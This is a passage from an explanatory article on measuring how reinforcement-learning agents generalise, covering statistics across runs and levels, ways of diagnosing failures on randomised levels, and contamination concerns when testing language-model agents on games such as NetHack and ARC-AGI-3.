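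Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation between runs. The usual correction is to use Student's t-distribution, which replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 4.30 and widens the 95% interval from ±9 points to about ±20.

### When more levels help more than more runs

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured each source of variation in a small grid world. The agent sees only the five-by-five patch in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The study trained 30 agents with an LSTM, a kind of network with memory, and 30 with a smaller network that has no memory. Each agent played 64 test maps, then replayed them three times with its weights unchanged.

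The agents without memory succeeded 58.9% of the time. The variance was 0.0032 between runs, 0.0911 between maps, 0.0184 for particular combinations of run and map, and 0.1313 for chance. With these values, the formula gives the following standard errors, in percentage points, for a claim about new maps.

| Training runs | 64 maps | 640 maps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Here, ten times as many maps help more than ten times as many runs. With only 64 maps, no number of runs could narrow the 95% interval to ±5 points. In the earlier example, where runs differed by 8 points, extra runs would have helped more than extra maps. A tester can tell which case applies by training a few agents and testing each several times on every level, as Reveron-Fonseca recommends.

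### Comparing two agents on the same levels

Testing two agents on the same levels is fairer than testing them on different ones, and it usually makes the comparison more precise. For example, both agents could play the same 200 mazes once each.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 136 | 4 |
| A fails | 14 | 46 |

Agent A solves 70% of the mazes and agent B solves 75%. If they had earned these scores on separate sets of 200 mazes, the standard error of the difference would be √((0.21 + 0.1875)/200) = 4.5 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance. Because they played the same 200 mazes, the tester can subtract the scores maze by maze. The difference is zero on 182 mazes, and the standard error of the average difference is 2.1 points, which makes B's lead about 2.4 standard errors.

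The general formula for the variance of the difference is

Var(x − y) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y),

where x and y are the two agents' scores on a level. The covariance is positive when the agents tend to find the same levels hard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the average difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the scores. It also notes that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from a few large reversals, which is another reason to publish the result for each level. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives similar advice for language models.

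The example compares two saved agents. To compare two learning methods, the tester needs several runs of each, and could also pair runs that share a random seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that pairing worked very well in a simulated economy with learned tax policies. Sharma compared policies with and without a basic income, using 22 shared seeds. In one experiment, the estimated change in an index of wealth inequality was −0.039, and the 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as about ten times as many independent runs.

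Pairing runs by training seed doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, the LSTM led by 25.1 points, with an interval of 20.8 to 29.5, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. The two networks' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across runs, so 30 unrelated runs of each would also give √((8.7² + 8.2²)/30) = 2.2. Pairing therefore added almost no precision, probably because the same seed leads two different networks to quite different experience. If the paired scores are negatively correlated, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

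Testing agents on the same levels doesn't remove all the uncertainty about new levels, because one agent's lead can be larger on some levels than on others. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that an interval of ±5 points around the LSTM's lead requires 21 pairs of runs if the claim concerns only the 64 test maps, but 178 pairs if it concerns new maps. Adding maps is therefore better than adding runs.

### How many training runs?

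*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one training run "an anecdote". The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of paired runs is roughly

R = 7.8 V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference from one pair of runs to the next. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, detecting a 20-point difference took 3 pairs of runs, a 10-point difference 11, and a 5-point difference 43.

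Scoring each run only as a pass or fail is much less efficient. The study counted a task as "acquired" if an agent reached at least 75% success at two consecutive checks during training. Replaying the same maps with the LSTM agents' saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that passed would take 93 pairs.

A few runs can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each baseline method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 runs because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

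Testing many differences makes a false finding more likely. If two methods are equally good in all of 16 games, independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist. The tester can correct for the number of comparisons or choose one main comparison in advance.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. Reveron-Fonseca suspected that the LSTM's memory was useful mainly for keeping track of time. A network of the same size, with no memory but with the current time step as an extra input, scored 3.3 points lower than the LSTM on 64 new maps. The interval for this difference, 0.9 to 6.0, excluded zero, but Reveron-Fonseca had required a lead of at least 15 points before crediting the LSTM's memory.

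### Test return first, gap second

The main result should be the average return on the test levels, reported with its uncertainty interval and the score for random play. The generalisation gap should be secondary, because agents that have learned very little also have a small gap, as Cobbe and colleagues found in some Procgen games.

The gap is also harder to measure precisely than the test return. The training and test levels differ, so the tester can't subtract the scores level by level. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 200 training levels and 70% of 200 test levels. The standard error is 3.2 points for the test score and up to 3.9 points for the gap.

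Keshari recommends measuring random play on both sets of levels. In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels, a gap of 0.39 that is within the range of chance. Random play learns nothing, so a gap of that size in a trained agent would not be evidence of memorisation.

Both scores must also use the same rule for choosing actions. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled actions as in training, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which was below the 1.17 from random play. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling, 25.79 against 22.89, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

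### Normalised return

Returns from different games need a common scale before anyone can average them. Cobbe and colleagues define

normalised return = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

where R is the agent's return. They set R_min by training a policy that cannot see the screen. R_max is the highest possible return or, where that is hard to calculate, an estimate of the best achievable one.

On Procgen's easy setting, Maze has an R_min of 5 and an R_max of 10. The returns on unseen mazes, 5.6 for PPO and 8.3 for ExpGen, normalise to 0.12 and 0.66, a much larger relative difference than between the raw scores. In Heist, PPO's return of 2.4 normalises to −0.17 because it is below the R_min of 3.5. The constants differ between the easy and hard settings, so a report has to specify which constants it uses.

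A normalised return of 0 is the return of a policy trained without seeing the screen. Such a policy can still learn that moving right usually helps in CoinRun. Random play earns less than this policy in most of the games Keshari tested, and random play's normalised return in CoinRun is −0.34.

Some papers divide each score by PPO's score instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) advise against this on Procgen because a few games can dominate the average. Liu and colleagues' percentage gains over an ordinary critic have the same weakness.

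### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Even on a common scale, one exceptional game can distort the mean. In Atari, some agents have a normalised score above 50 in James Bond, where a person scores 1. The median avoids this, but an agent could score zero in almost half the games without changing it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM). The tester pools the normalised scores from all runs and games, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. Five runs on each of 16 games give 80 scores, so the IQM is the average of the middle 40. To test how reliable such summaries are, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Comparing algorithms reliably by the median took 50 to 100 runs, while the IQM had much narrower confidence intervals.

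They calculate the intervals with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of the resulting scores.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

Bootstrap intervals worked well in tests with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it needs more data than Student's t to give tight intervals. For a single game with three to five runs, the t interval is safer if the scores have no extreme outliers.

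This bootstrap resamples runs but not levels, so its interval leaves out the s_level²/L term. To make a claim about new levels, a tester can resample the levels too, keeping all results from each level together.

The IQM can hide the failures a generalisation test is meant to find, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores. An agent that scores 0.8 in 12 games and 0 in the other four has a mean of 0.6, but its IQM is 0.8, the same as if it had scored 0.8 in all 16. The IQM is also unsuitable for individual successes and failures, because an agent that failed on 20% of levels would get a perfect score. Cobbe and colleagues prefer the mean for Procgen because they designed the games to be similarly difficult. Reporting both is sensible, and a large difference between them is a reason to look at the separate games.

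Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the probability that one method beats another in a randomly chosen game. For methods whose creators had claimed an improvement on Procgen, the probability was often only 50% to 70%. In one case it was 40% to 50%, so the method claimed to be better was no more likely to win than to lose. The probability doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so it has to be reported with the scores.

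### The average and the worst level

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might have a 70% chance on every level, or it might always solve 70% of the levels and never solve the rest. A tester who runs only one episode per level cannot distinguish these cases. With ten episodes per level, the tester can plot the share of levels on which the agent's success rate exceeds 10%, 20% and so on. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the same kind of plot for scores from different runs and games.

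Some researchers score an agent by its result on its worst level. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, search for short programs that can control characters in 14 games. They score each program by its lowest result over 5 to 50 level seeds, depending on the game. They use the minimum because an unusually easy level cannot inflate it, and because the search can reject a program as soon as its result on one level falls below the best program's minimum. On average, the search needed only 1.07 episodes per program.

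An agent's minimum score can be far below its average. In MouseCats, a game with 50 test levels, the PPO agent averaged 3,031 but had a minimum of 595. The best program had a minimum of 1,572, so it ranks above PPO on minimum score. Gumin and colleagues don't report the program's average, so the order might be different for typical levels. Comparing minimums also favours the programs because the search selected them by minimum score, while PPO trains to maximise average return.

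An agent's minimum score tends to fall as the number of test levels grows. If an agent fails on 5% of a generator's levels, the chance that a test of L levels includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^L. This is 23% with 5 levels and 92% with 50, so the agent would usually pass every level in the smaller test but fail at least one in the larger. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected minimum is 100/(L + 1), or about 17 with 5 levels and 2 with 50. Minimum scores are therefore comparable only between agents tested on the same number of levels, and preferably on the same levels, as in each of Gumin and colleagues' games.

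The average over the worst 10% of levels is a more stable measure of poor performance, because it settles towards a fixed value as the number of levels grows. It still gives hard levels more weight than the ordinary average does. If a single failure would be serious, the tester should report the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails none of L levels, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/L for large L, which is 6% for 50 levels and 0.3% for 1,000. With five levels, the exact limit is 45%.

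The worst levels also need checking before anyone draws conclusions from them. An impossible level gives every agent a minimum score of zero, so it provides no information about any of them. On a solvable level, the lowest score may be partly due to bad luck, which the tester can check by running more episodes there.

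## Finding the cause when an agent fails on randomised levels

Suppose an agent reliably solves one fixed maze, but the success rate on random mazes is 15%. The tester should first check whether both results come from the same agent. An agent trained only on the fixed maze had no chance to learn about others, so the tester should next train a new agent on a set of mazes, say 200. If that agent also fails on new mazes, its scores on three sets of levels help narrow down the cause.

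### What the pattern of scores suggests

The table gives invented success rates for a game in which random play succeeds 10% of the time. The altered levels break a pattern in the levels the generator normally produces, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

| Training levels | New levels, same generator | Altered levels | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | 12% | Memorisation | Train on more levels |
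| 14% | 12% | 11% | Failure to learn | Check the causes below |
| 95% | 93% | 20% | Reliance on something the generator keeps constant | Change one feature at a time |
| 55% | 30% | 25% | Partial learning and some memorisation | Improve learning first |

A score is "low" if it is close to the score from random play, which the tester has to measure on each set of levels. An agent that trains on an unlimited supply of levels can't produce the first pattern, because nearly all its training levels are new to it.

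If the agent appears to have memorised its training levels, training on more levels should raise its score on new ones. When levels are scarce, regularisation can help by discouraging the network from fitting details of its training data. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and improved their scores on new levels with methods that included penalising large weights and covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these methods, but the agents trained that way also trained for longer than most of the others.

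The remedy that works is a clue to what the agent memorised. Zisselman and colleagues found that exploring at test time helped most in Maze, Heist and Jumper, while a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features did best in BigFish, Plunder and Climber. (The flipped-reward test would show only that the agent *could* have memorised its levels.)

A failure to learn has more possible causes, and each needs its own control experiment.

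### Are the levels solvable?

Random levels may be harder than the fixed one, and some may be impossible. For a maze, a program that searches for a solution can settle this. If a game is too complex for such a program, a person can play a sample of levels instead.

Another control is to train a separate agent, or specialist, on each of several random levels. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) did this with 64 versions of CartPole with different pole lengths. A single agent trained on all 64 versions completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, even when tested on the pole lengths it had trained on. The versions were mostly solvable one at a time, so the difficulty lay in learning them together. A tester who repeats this comparison should report how much practice each agent gets, because a general agent that trains for as long as one specialist gets only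 1/64 as much practice on each level.

### Does the agent ever find the reward?

If almost no training episodes earn any reward from the task, the tester can start some episodes close to the goal or add easier levels. If the agent then learns, the problem was exploration, and an exploration bonus may help.

Finding the reward can be harder on a fixed level than on randomised ones. For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one level on which random play would almost never find the reward. After 200 million steps on that level, PPO's average return was 0 in every game. A larger set of levels usually includes some easy ones, where the agent can start learning. Success on a fixed level may therefore mean only that its reward was easy to find.

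### Is the network too small?

In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues compared four networks on the 16 Procgen games. The smallest, a simple convolutional network that researchers often used for Atari, almost completely failed to train. The other three were versions of the deeper IMPALA network with one, two and four times the usual number of channels (filters per layer), and so roughly one, four and sixteen times as many weights. The larger networks learned faster on the full range of levels and did better on new levels after training on only 500. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the small network's failure, because the researchers tried other settings and found no obvious gains.

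Whether a network is too small depends on the game. In the original CoinRun, the same kind of small network solved about 90% of levels when the supply of training levels was unlimited. The control is to widen the network, adjust the learning rate and keep everything else the same. If the training return on many levels rises, the network was at least part of the problem.

More recent work has changed other parts of the network. *Impoola* (2025) adds global average pooling to the IMPALA network, reducing each final feature map to a single number. This makes the network less sensitive to an object's exact position without adding any weights. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) studies image size. One of its networks has 4.4 million weights and receives 96 by 96 pixel images instead of Procgen's usual 64 by 64. Before blaming the network, a tester should check that a person can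 identify every important object in the image the agent receives.

### Is the algorithm unsuitable?

Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow, the improved form of DQN. With its default settings, Rainbow learned almost nothing useful. The researchers suspected that the variety of levels made its updates too noisy, so they averaged updates from eight parallel workers, which greatly improved its scores. Rainbow then did much better than PPO in several games, but it scored poorly in others and remained unstable for reasons the researchers could not explain. PPO was much more consistent. Both algorithms trained on the full range of levels, so Rainbow's low scores came from a failure to learn rather than from memorisation.

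Algorithms that estimate the value of each action, as Rainbow does, have since improved. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that better exploration helped in most of the games where such algorithms could make progress. These algorithms still did much worse than PPO-style methods in Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner, which the paper attributes to the long-range planning these games require. The DQN variant that Chen and colleagues designed to stabilise value estimates, rather than to improve exploration, also did poorly in Chaser, Heist and Maze.

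The 2019 result is therefore a good reason to try a second algorithm, but not to rule out a whole family of them. It also shows that default settings may not carry over from fixed games to randomised ones. Keshari cites 2026 work by Beukman and colleagues, who found that PPO too often stops improving before it solves a task, and that running more copies of the environment in parallel can prevent this.

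### Is the agent missing information?

In a fixed environment, an agent can adapt to friction without observing it, because friction never changes. When friction varies between levels, the best action may differ even when the observation is the same. Benjamins and colleagues give an example in which the same action in the same state earns a reward of 10 on one level and 1 on another. If the other action earns 1 on the first level and 10 on the second, and the two levels are equally common, an agent that can't tell them apart averages 5.5 whatever it does, while one that can tell them apart can average 10.

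The control is to add the hidden context to the observation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) did this in four tasks. It also tested agents that inferred the context from earlier moves, using a network trained together with the policy. The table gives the area under the training curve, averaged over ten runs, so higher numbers mean faster or better learning.

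| Task | What varied | Context hidden | Context revealed | Context inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 510,677 |
| Pendulum | Pendulum length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −78,892 |
| CartPole | Time between steps | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,528 |
| Ant | Weight of the robot's torso | 57,552 | −20,673 | 62,282 |

The large gain in MountainCar makes sense because the engine's power could be negative, which made the same action push the car the other way. In CartPole, the agent evidently didn't need the information. In Ant, revealing the weight made learning much worse, but agents that inferred the context did slightly better than agents without it. How the agent receives the information therefore matters.

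If performance improves a lot when the agent is shown the features that vary, that is strong evidence that missing information was a cause. No improvement is only weak evidence against it, and the effect can differ even within the same task. Benjamins and colleagues also varied the pendulum's length and found that revealing it made no meaningful difference to average performance. It is best to reveal only the features that vary and to put them on the same scale as the other inputs, so that one very large number doesn't disrupt training.

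### Can the agent remember what it has seen?

An agent that sees only part of a new maze at a time has to remember what it has already seen. In a fixed maze, it may succeed without any memory of the current episode, because it can store the layout in its weights during training.

The simplest control is to show the agent the whole map. If its score rises sharply, the problem is memory or exploration. Procgen allows the reverse comparison in games such as Maze and Heist, where a memory mode limits the agent's view to a small area around it. In the ordinary versions of the games, agents with and without memory score about the same.

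A network with memory can still fail to generalise. The agents in RandomMazes had an LSTM, but after training on 1,000 mazes they solved 92% of those and only 68% of new ones. When trained on an unlimited supply of mazes, the same network solved 99%. Its memory was therefore sufficient, and the lower score came from training on too few mazes.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze to measure memory separately from other skills. The agent sees a new 3D maze from a first-person view and has to repeatedly find objects of a given colour. An agent that remembers where they are can go straight to them. The table gives the average number of objects found per episode.

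| Player | 9×9 maze | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that knows the layout | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| One human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Dreamer, 2022 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer with extra training on object positions, 2022 | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| R2I with updates during the episode, 2026 | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

Dreamer learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. The human scores show that the large mazes are playable, so their difficulty can't fully explain Dreamer's low scores. The extra training required the model to predict where the objects were, which encouraged it to remember them. The resulting gains are good evidence that poor memory was limiting Dreamer's scores.

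The tester can also plot how much reward the agent earns in each part of an episode. The human player found objects faster as the episode went on, whereas an agent that remembers nothing should not speed up. Another check is to train a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal state. In the smallest mazes, a probe of Dreamer's model identified 94% of the layout, compared with 84% for a model without memory. In the largest mazes, the figures were 80.5% and 78.7%, so Dreamer's model had retained almost nothing about the layout.

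The way an agent trains can also prevent it from using its memory. Episodes last 1,000 steps or more, but Dreamer normally trains on sequences of 48 steps and starts each one with an empty memory. Carrying the memory over from one sequence to the next, as in the table, raised its score in the 11×11 mazes from 20.4 to 31.4.

Most recently, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took R2I, a relative of Dreamer with a different kind of memory network, and kept updating its weights during each test episode. Its score in the largest mazes rose from 42.0 to 54.1, still below the human player's, although the agent beat that player in the three smaller sizes. In a two-dimensional version of the game, updates based only on old training data barely changed the score (171.6 to 171.7), while updates that included the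 current episode raised it to 244.3, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain. These are not zero-shot results, however, because the weights change during the test.

### From one level to many

If there is time for only one experiment, the most informative one varies the number of training levels from one to thousands. The tester keeps the network, algorithm and total number of training steps the same, then plots the scores on training levels and new levels. Each cell in this table gives an invented score on training levels, then one on new levels. Random play again succeeds 10% of the time.

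| Likely cause | 1 level | 100 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training levels | 98%, 10% | 97%, 45% | 94%, 93% |
| Small network, missing information or poor memory | 98%, 10% | 45%, 18% | 22%, 21% |
| Reward too hard to find on the single level | 0%, 10% | 60%, 40% | 90%, 89% |
| Training and test settings don't match | 98%, 10% | 97%, 11% | 94%, 11% |

RandomMazes fits the first row, since the score on new mazes rose with the number of training mazes while the training score stayed above 90%. CoinRun's small network shows a mild version of the pattern in the second row, because its training score fell as levels were added while the deeper network's hardly changed. The sweep can't separate the causes in that row, so the tester still has to widen the network, reveal the context or show the whole map to tell them apart.

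The last row could also mean that 10,000 levels are too few. The tester can check this by training the agent on an unlimited supply of levels, because the training and test scores should then agree, apart from chance variation. If they don't, the tester should check whether training and testing differ in the difficulty setting, the image processing or the rule for choosing actions.

Adding levels gives the agent less practice on each one. If the training score is still rising at the end of a run, the tester should train for longer before concluding that the network is the problem. On Procgen's easy setting, a sweep of five sizes with three runs each takes about 45 GPU hours.

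### Predicting generalisation from the weights

A quicker approach would be to inspect a trained network and predict how well it will generalise. In November 2025, *Leveraging weights signals* tested this with two kinds of predictor. One treated the agent's weights as an image, and the other used summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the smallest and largest weights. Both learned from agents whose average reward on unseen levels was already known.

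In MiniGrid, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.941 for the image-based predictor and 0.885 for the statistical one. In CoinRun, the correlations were only 0.423 and 0.568, respectively. A correlation of 0.568 leaves about two-thirds of the variation between agents unexplained. The MiniGrid agents had an unusually wide range of scores by design, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

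Each game needed its own predictor and its own choice of statistics, and all the agents used a small three-layer network. The CoinRun part of the study involved training 3,000 agents and testing each on 500 levels, or 1.5 million test episodes in all. For someone with a few agents to check, running them on new levels takes far less work. The prediction also doesn't show why an agent fails, since an agent that memorised its levels and one that learned nothing can both score badly on new ones.

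The predictor may be more useful during training. Changing PPO's objective to favour weights with a high predicted score improved average performance on unseen levels in both games, over 30 agents.

### A worked case: Heist

In the Procgen game Heist, the player collects coloured keys, opens the matching locks and steals a gem. The gem is worth 10 and nothing else earns a reward, so an average return of 3 means the agent succeeds on 30% of levels.

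After 8 million steps, Keshari's agents succeeded on 29% of new levels, no better than random play (32%). On the training levels, they succeeded on 44%, compared with 35% for random play, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Because the agents had barely learned the training levels, the result is closer to a failure to learn than to memorisation, despite the gap between training and new levels.

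Unsolvable levels are an unlikely cause. ExpGen, which was also trained on 200 levels, has an average return of 7.4 on new Heist levels, so at least about 74% of them are solvable. A lack of rewards is also unlikely, because random play finds the gem about a third of the time, although levels with many locks may rarely provide any reward. Memory is not an obvious problem either, because the ordinary game shows the whole maze and the keys the player has collected.

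The agents' actions were still nearly random. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was 95% of the maximum. That is consistent with a failure to learn but doesn't prove it. In Miner, entropy was 77% of the maximum, yet the agents scored five times as much as random play. Some of the randomness doesn't affect play, because several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect in a given game.

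Keshari's longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. Success rose to 69% on the training levels but still matched random play on new ones. The network and algorithm could therefore learn many of the training levels, but the agent was now memorising them. Because the number of steps and the number of copies changed together, the experiment can't show which change fixed the learning problem.

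Changing the network didn't help much. A network that combined image features at several scales had a smaller gap than the standard one, but neither did clearly better than random play on new levels. ExpGen succeeded with the same number of training levels, which suggests that 200 levels can be enough and that the problem is what PPO learns from them.

The diagnosis is that the agent first failed to learn, then memorised the training levels once training improved. Repeating Keshari's longer training with 800, 3,200 and 12,800 levels would test this. If success on new levels rises well above 32% while the training score stays high, PPO needed more levels. If the training score falls towards random play, the next thing to try is a wider network.

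## Testing agents built on pretrained language models

Most of the agents discussed so far started with random weights, so a tester could list every level they had trained on. An agent built on a language model starts with weights that a company has trained on text and images from much of the internet. That material can include maps of the test game, walkthroughs, recordings of people playing it and answers to benchmark questions. An agent that has never trained in an environment may therefore have already learned a lot about it, and people outside the company can rarely check whether it has.

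The model also needs a harness, the program that connects it to the game. The harness passes each observation to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier game the model can look back on. Some harnesses also let the model write files, run code or search the web. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### What a new seed hides

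Suppose someone has published the solution to level 7 of the five-junction maze, along with a guide explaining that the arrows show the correct turns. A language model trained on both could solve level 7 from memory. A new level seed changes the layout, so the published solution no longer helps, but the model could still do well by following the guide, without learning anything from playing.

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is a real example. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of more than 50 levels, escape, and offer it to a god. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *The NetHack Learning Environment* that, because the game generates new levels each time, its wiki and fan-written guides can't give step-by-step routes, so they explain how monsters and objects behave. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn all of that by trial and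 error, whereas a language model may have learned most of it in pretraining.

This suggests three tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the training data may contain | What success is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Published fixed map | The rules, the map and a full solution | Carrying out a long task, possibly along a known route |
| New map of a known game | The rules and advice on strategy | Applying that knowledge to an unfamiliar layout |
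| Game with new rules | Experience of other games | Working out the rules and the goal while playing |

### Published maps: Pokémon, Portal and text adventures

*Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 role-playing game, has the same map in every copy, and players have published complete walkthroughs. By mid-2026, models from two companies had finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten the game. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots.

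GPT-6 Astra later completed *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game with fixed levels. Notebookcheck reports that the model had no walkthrough, only a tool for pressing buttons and another that paused the game while the model planned its next moves.

These are impressive results, since even an agent that has memorised a route has to read the screen, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes for many hours. But a model that isn't given a walkthrough during the game may still have seen one in training. The same is true of *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of Infocom's classic text adventures, which can take people more than 30 hours and need hundreds of precise actions. The benchmark bans external tools, so a model can't look up a solution, but it may be able to recall one.

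A tester can check whether a model has memorised a game's map by asking it to write out the route before showing it the game. If it can, the map was in its training data. If it can't, the check is inconclusive, because the model may still recall the route when it sees a familiar room. A better check is to move an important object, as in tests that moved the coin in CoinRun, and see whether the agent still heads for the old location.

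Writing a new adventure avoids the problem only until someone publishes it. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one built from scratch in April 2026, with ten rooms, three keys and a room that rotates when the player turns a crank. No model solved it until Claude Opus 5 did that August. The post also explains where to find the crank's handle and where to take it, so a model trained on the post could have part of the solution.

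### New maps of known games: NetHack and Slay the Spire

*BALROG* (2024) is a benchmark that tests language models on several games with changing levels, including NetHack. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a list of valid actions, instructions and a text description of what it can see at each step. In NetHack, a score of 0 means the agent is still at the starting point and 100 means it ascended. The score depends on how deep the agent got or how experienced its character became, whichever is further along. In the first results on BALROG's NetHack Learning Environment, from 2024, the best model, o1-preview, averaged 1.57 over five seeds, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37.

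Those scores are now out of date. On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played through a terminal on a public server. It wrote its own harness, including helper programs for tedious parts of the game, and kept its notes in files. It could also consult reference material, including the game's source code.

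A comparison with the 2024 scores can't separate the effect of a better model from that of far better tools. The tools alone were probably not enough, because several models struggled with a harness that Kenny built by hand in January 2026. The dungeon was new in every game, so a stored route can't explain the win. Knowledge of the rules probably explains a good deal of the win, but this experiment can't show how much.

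One win also falls far short of the standard Küttler and colleagues set in 2020. They would consider NetHack solved once agents ascend ten times in a row, on unseen seeds, with a random character each time. An agent needs a win rate of about 93% to have an even chance of doing that. Astra won one game out of three and played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the stronger starting characters. Küttler and colleagues believed their goal was out of reach for the foreseeable future, but that no longer seems safe to assume.

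Success rates over many games are more informative than a first win. *Slay the Spire* is a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a randomly generated tower. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the best models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, although they could barely beat the game months earlier. The hardest setting therefore has much more room left to show differences between models.

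The game's sequel falls between the second and third tests. It came out in March 2026 with the same basic structure but new characters, cards and mechanics, and *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) uses it for that reason. Training data that ends before March 2026 covers how this kind of game works but not how the new cards interact. Later models' training data will include guides written by players.

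### New rules: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no instructions or stated goal.

The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people need the first time they play. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public. Because exploration uses up actions, an agent that tries everything may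 finish the game but will score badly.

Some of the games are public and others are hidden. ARC Prize (2026) argues that agents can't memorise the hidden ones. Holding out whole games, not just levels, means an agent can't rely on already knowing the rules or the layout.

Scores on the hidden games rose quickly in 2026. In spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Such efficiency is much better evidence of fast learning on hidden games than on published ones, where an agent may have memorised the solution and so have no need to explore.

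Static puzzles are a poor substitute for a test in which the agent has to act. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar static puzzles (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3, which requires the agent to act, they score 72.44% and 2.55%.

The games are hidden from the public, but a commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so each test sends the developer pictures of the games. There is no evidence that anyone has trained on these pictures, but a system that runs offline avoids the risk. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning solutions can run offline, scored 72.56%.

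ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a perfect score does not show how an agent would handle randomness or a task with no clear end.

### How the harness changes the score

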